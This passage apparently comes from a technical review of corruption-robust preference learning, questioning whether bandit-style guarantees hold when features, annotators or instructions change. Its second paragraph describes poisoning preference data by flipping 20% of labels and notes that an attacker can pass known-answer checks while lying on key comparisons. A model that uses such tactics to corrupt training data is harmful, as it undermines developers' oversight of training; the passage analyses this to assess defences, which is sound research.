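The linear bandit guarantees also assume known, fixed features. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using a language model without its last layer as the feature map. But training usually changes the other layers too, and their theorem for neural networks includes an error term that doesn't vanish however much data the learner has. The theory also assumes a fixed utility function, while developers may change annotators or instructions between rounds. None of the experiments above tests a corruption guarantee under either kind of change.

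The corruption budget is no easier to know. In one test, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 20% of the answers and chose the assumed budget that brought the trained policy closest to the clean one. The guarantee requires a budget of at least 20%, but only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets were that large. A real developer also has no clean policy to compare with. Questions with known answers can reveal careless annotators, but an attacker can answer those honestly and lie only on the comparisons that matter.
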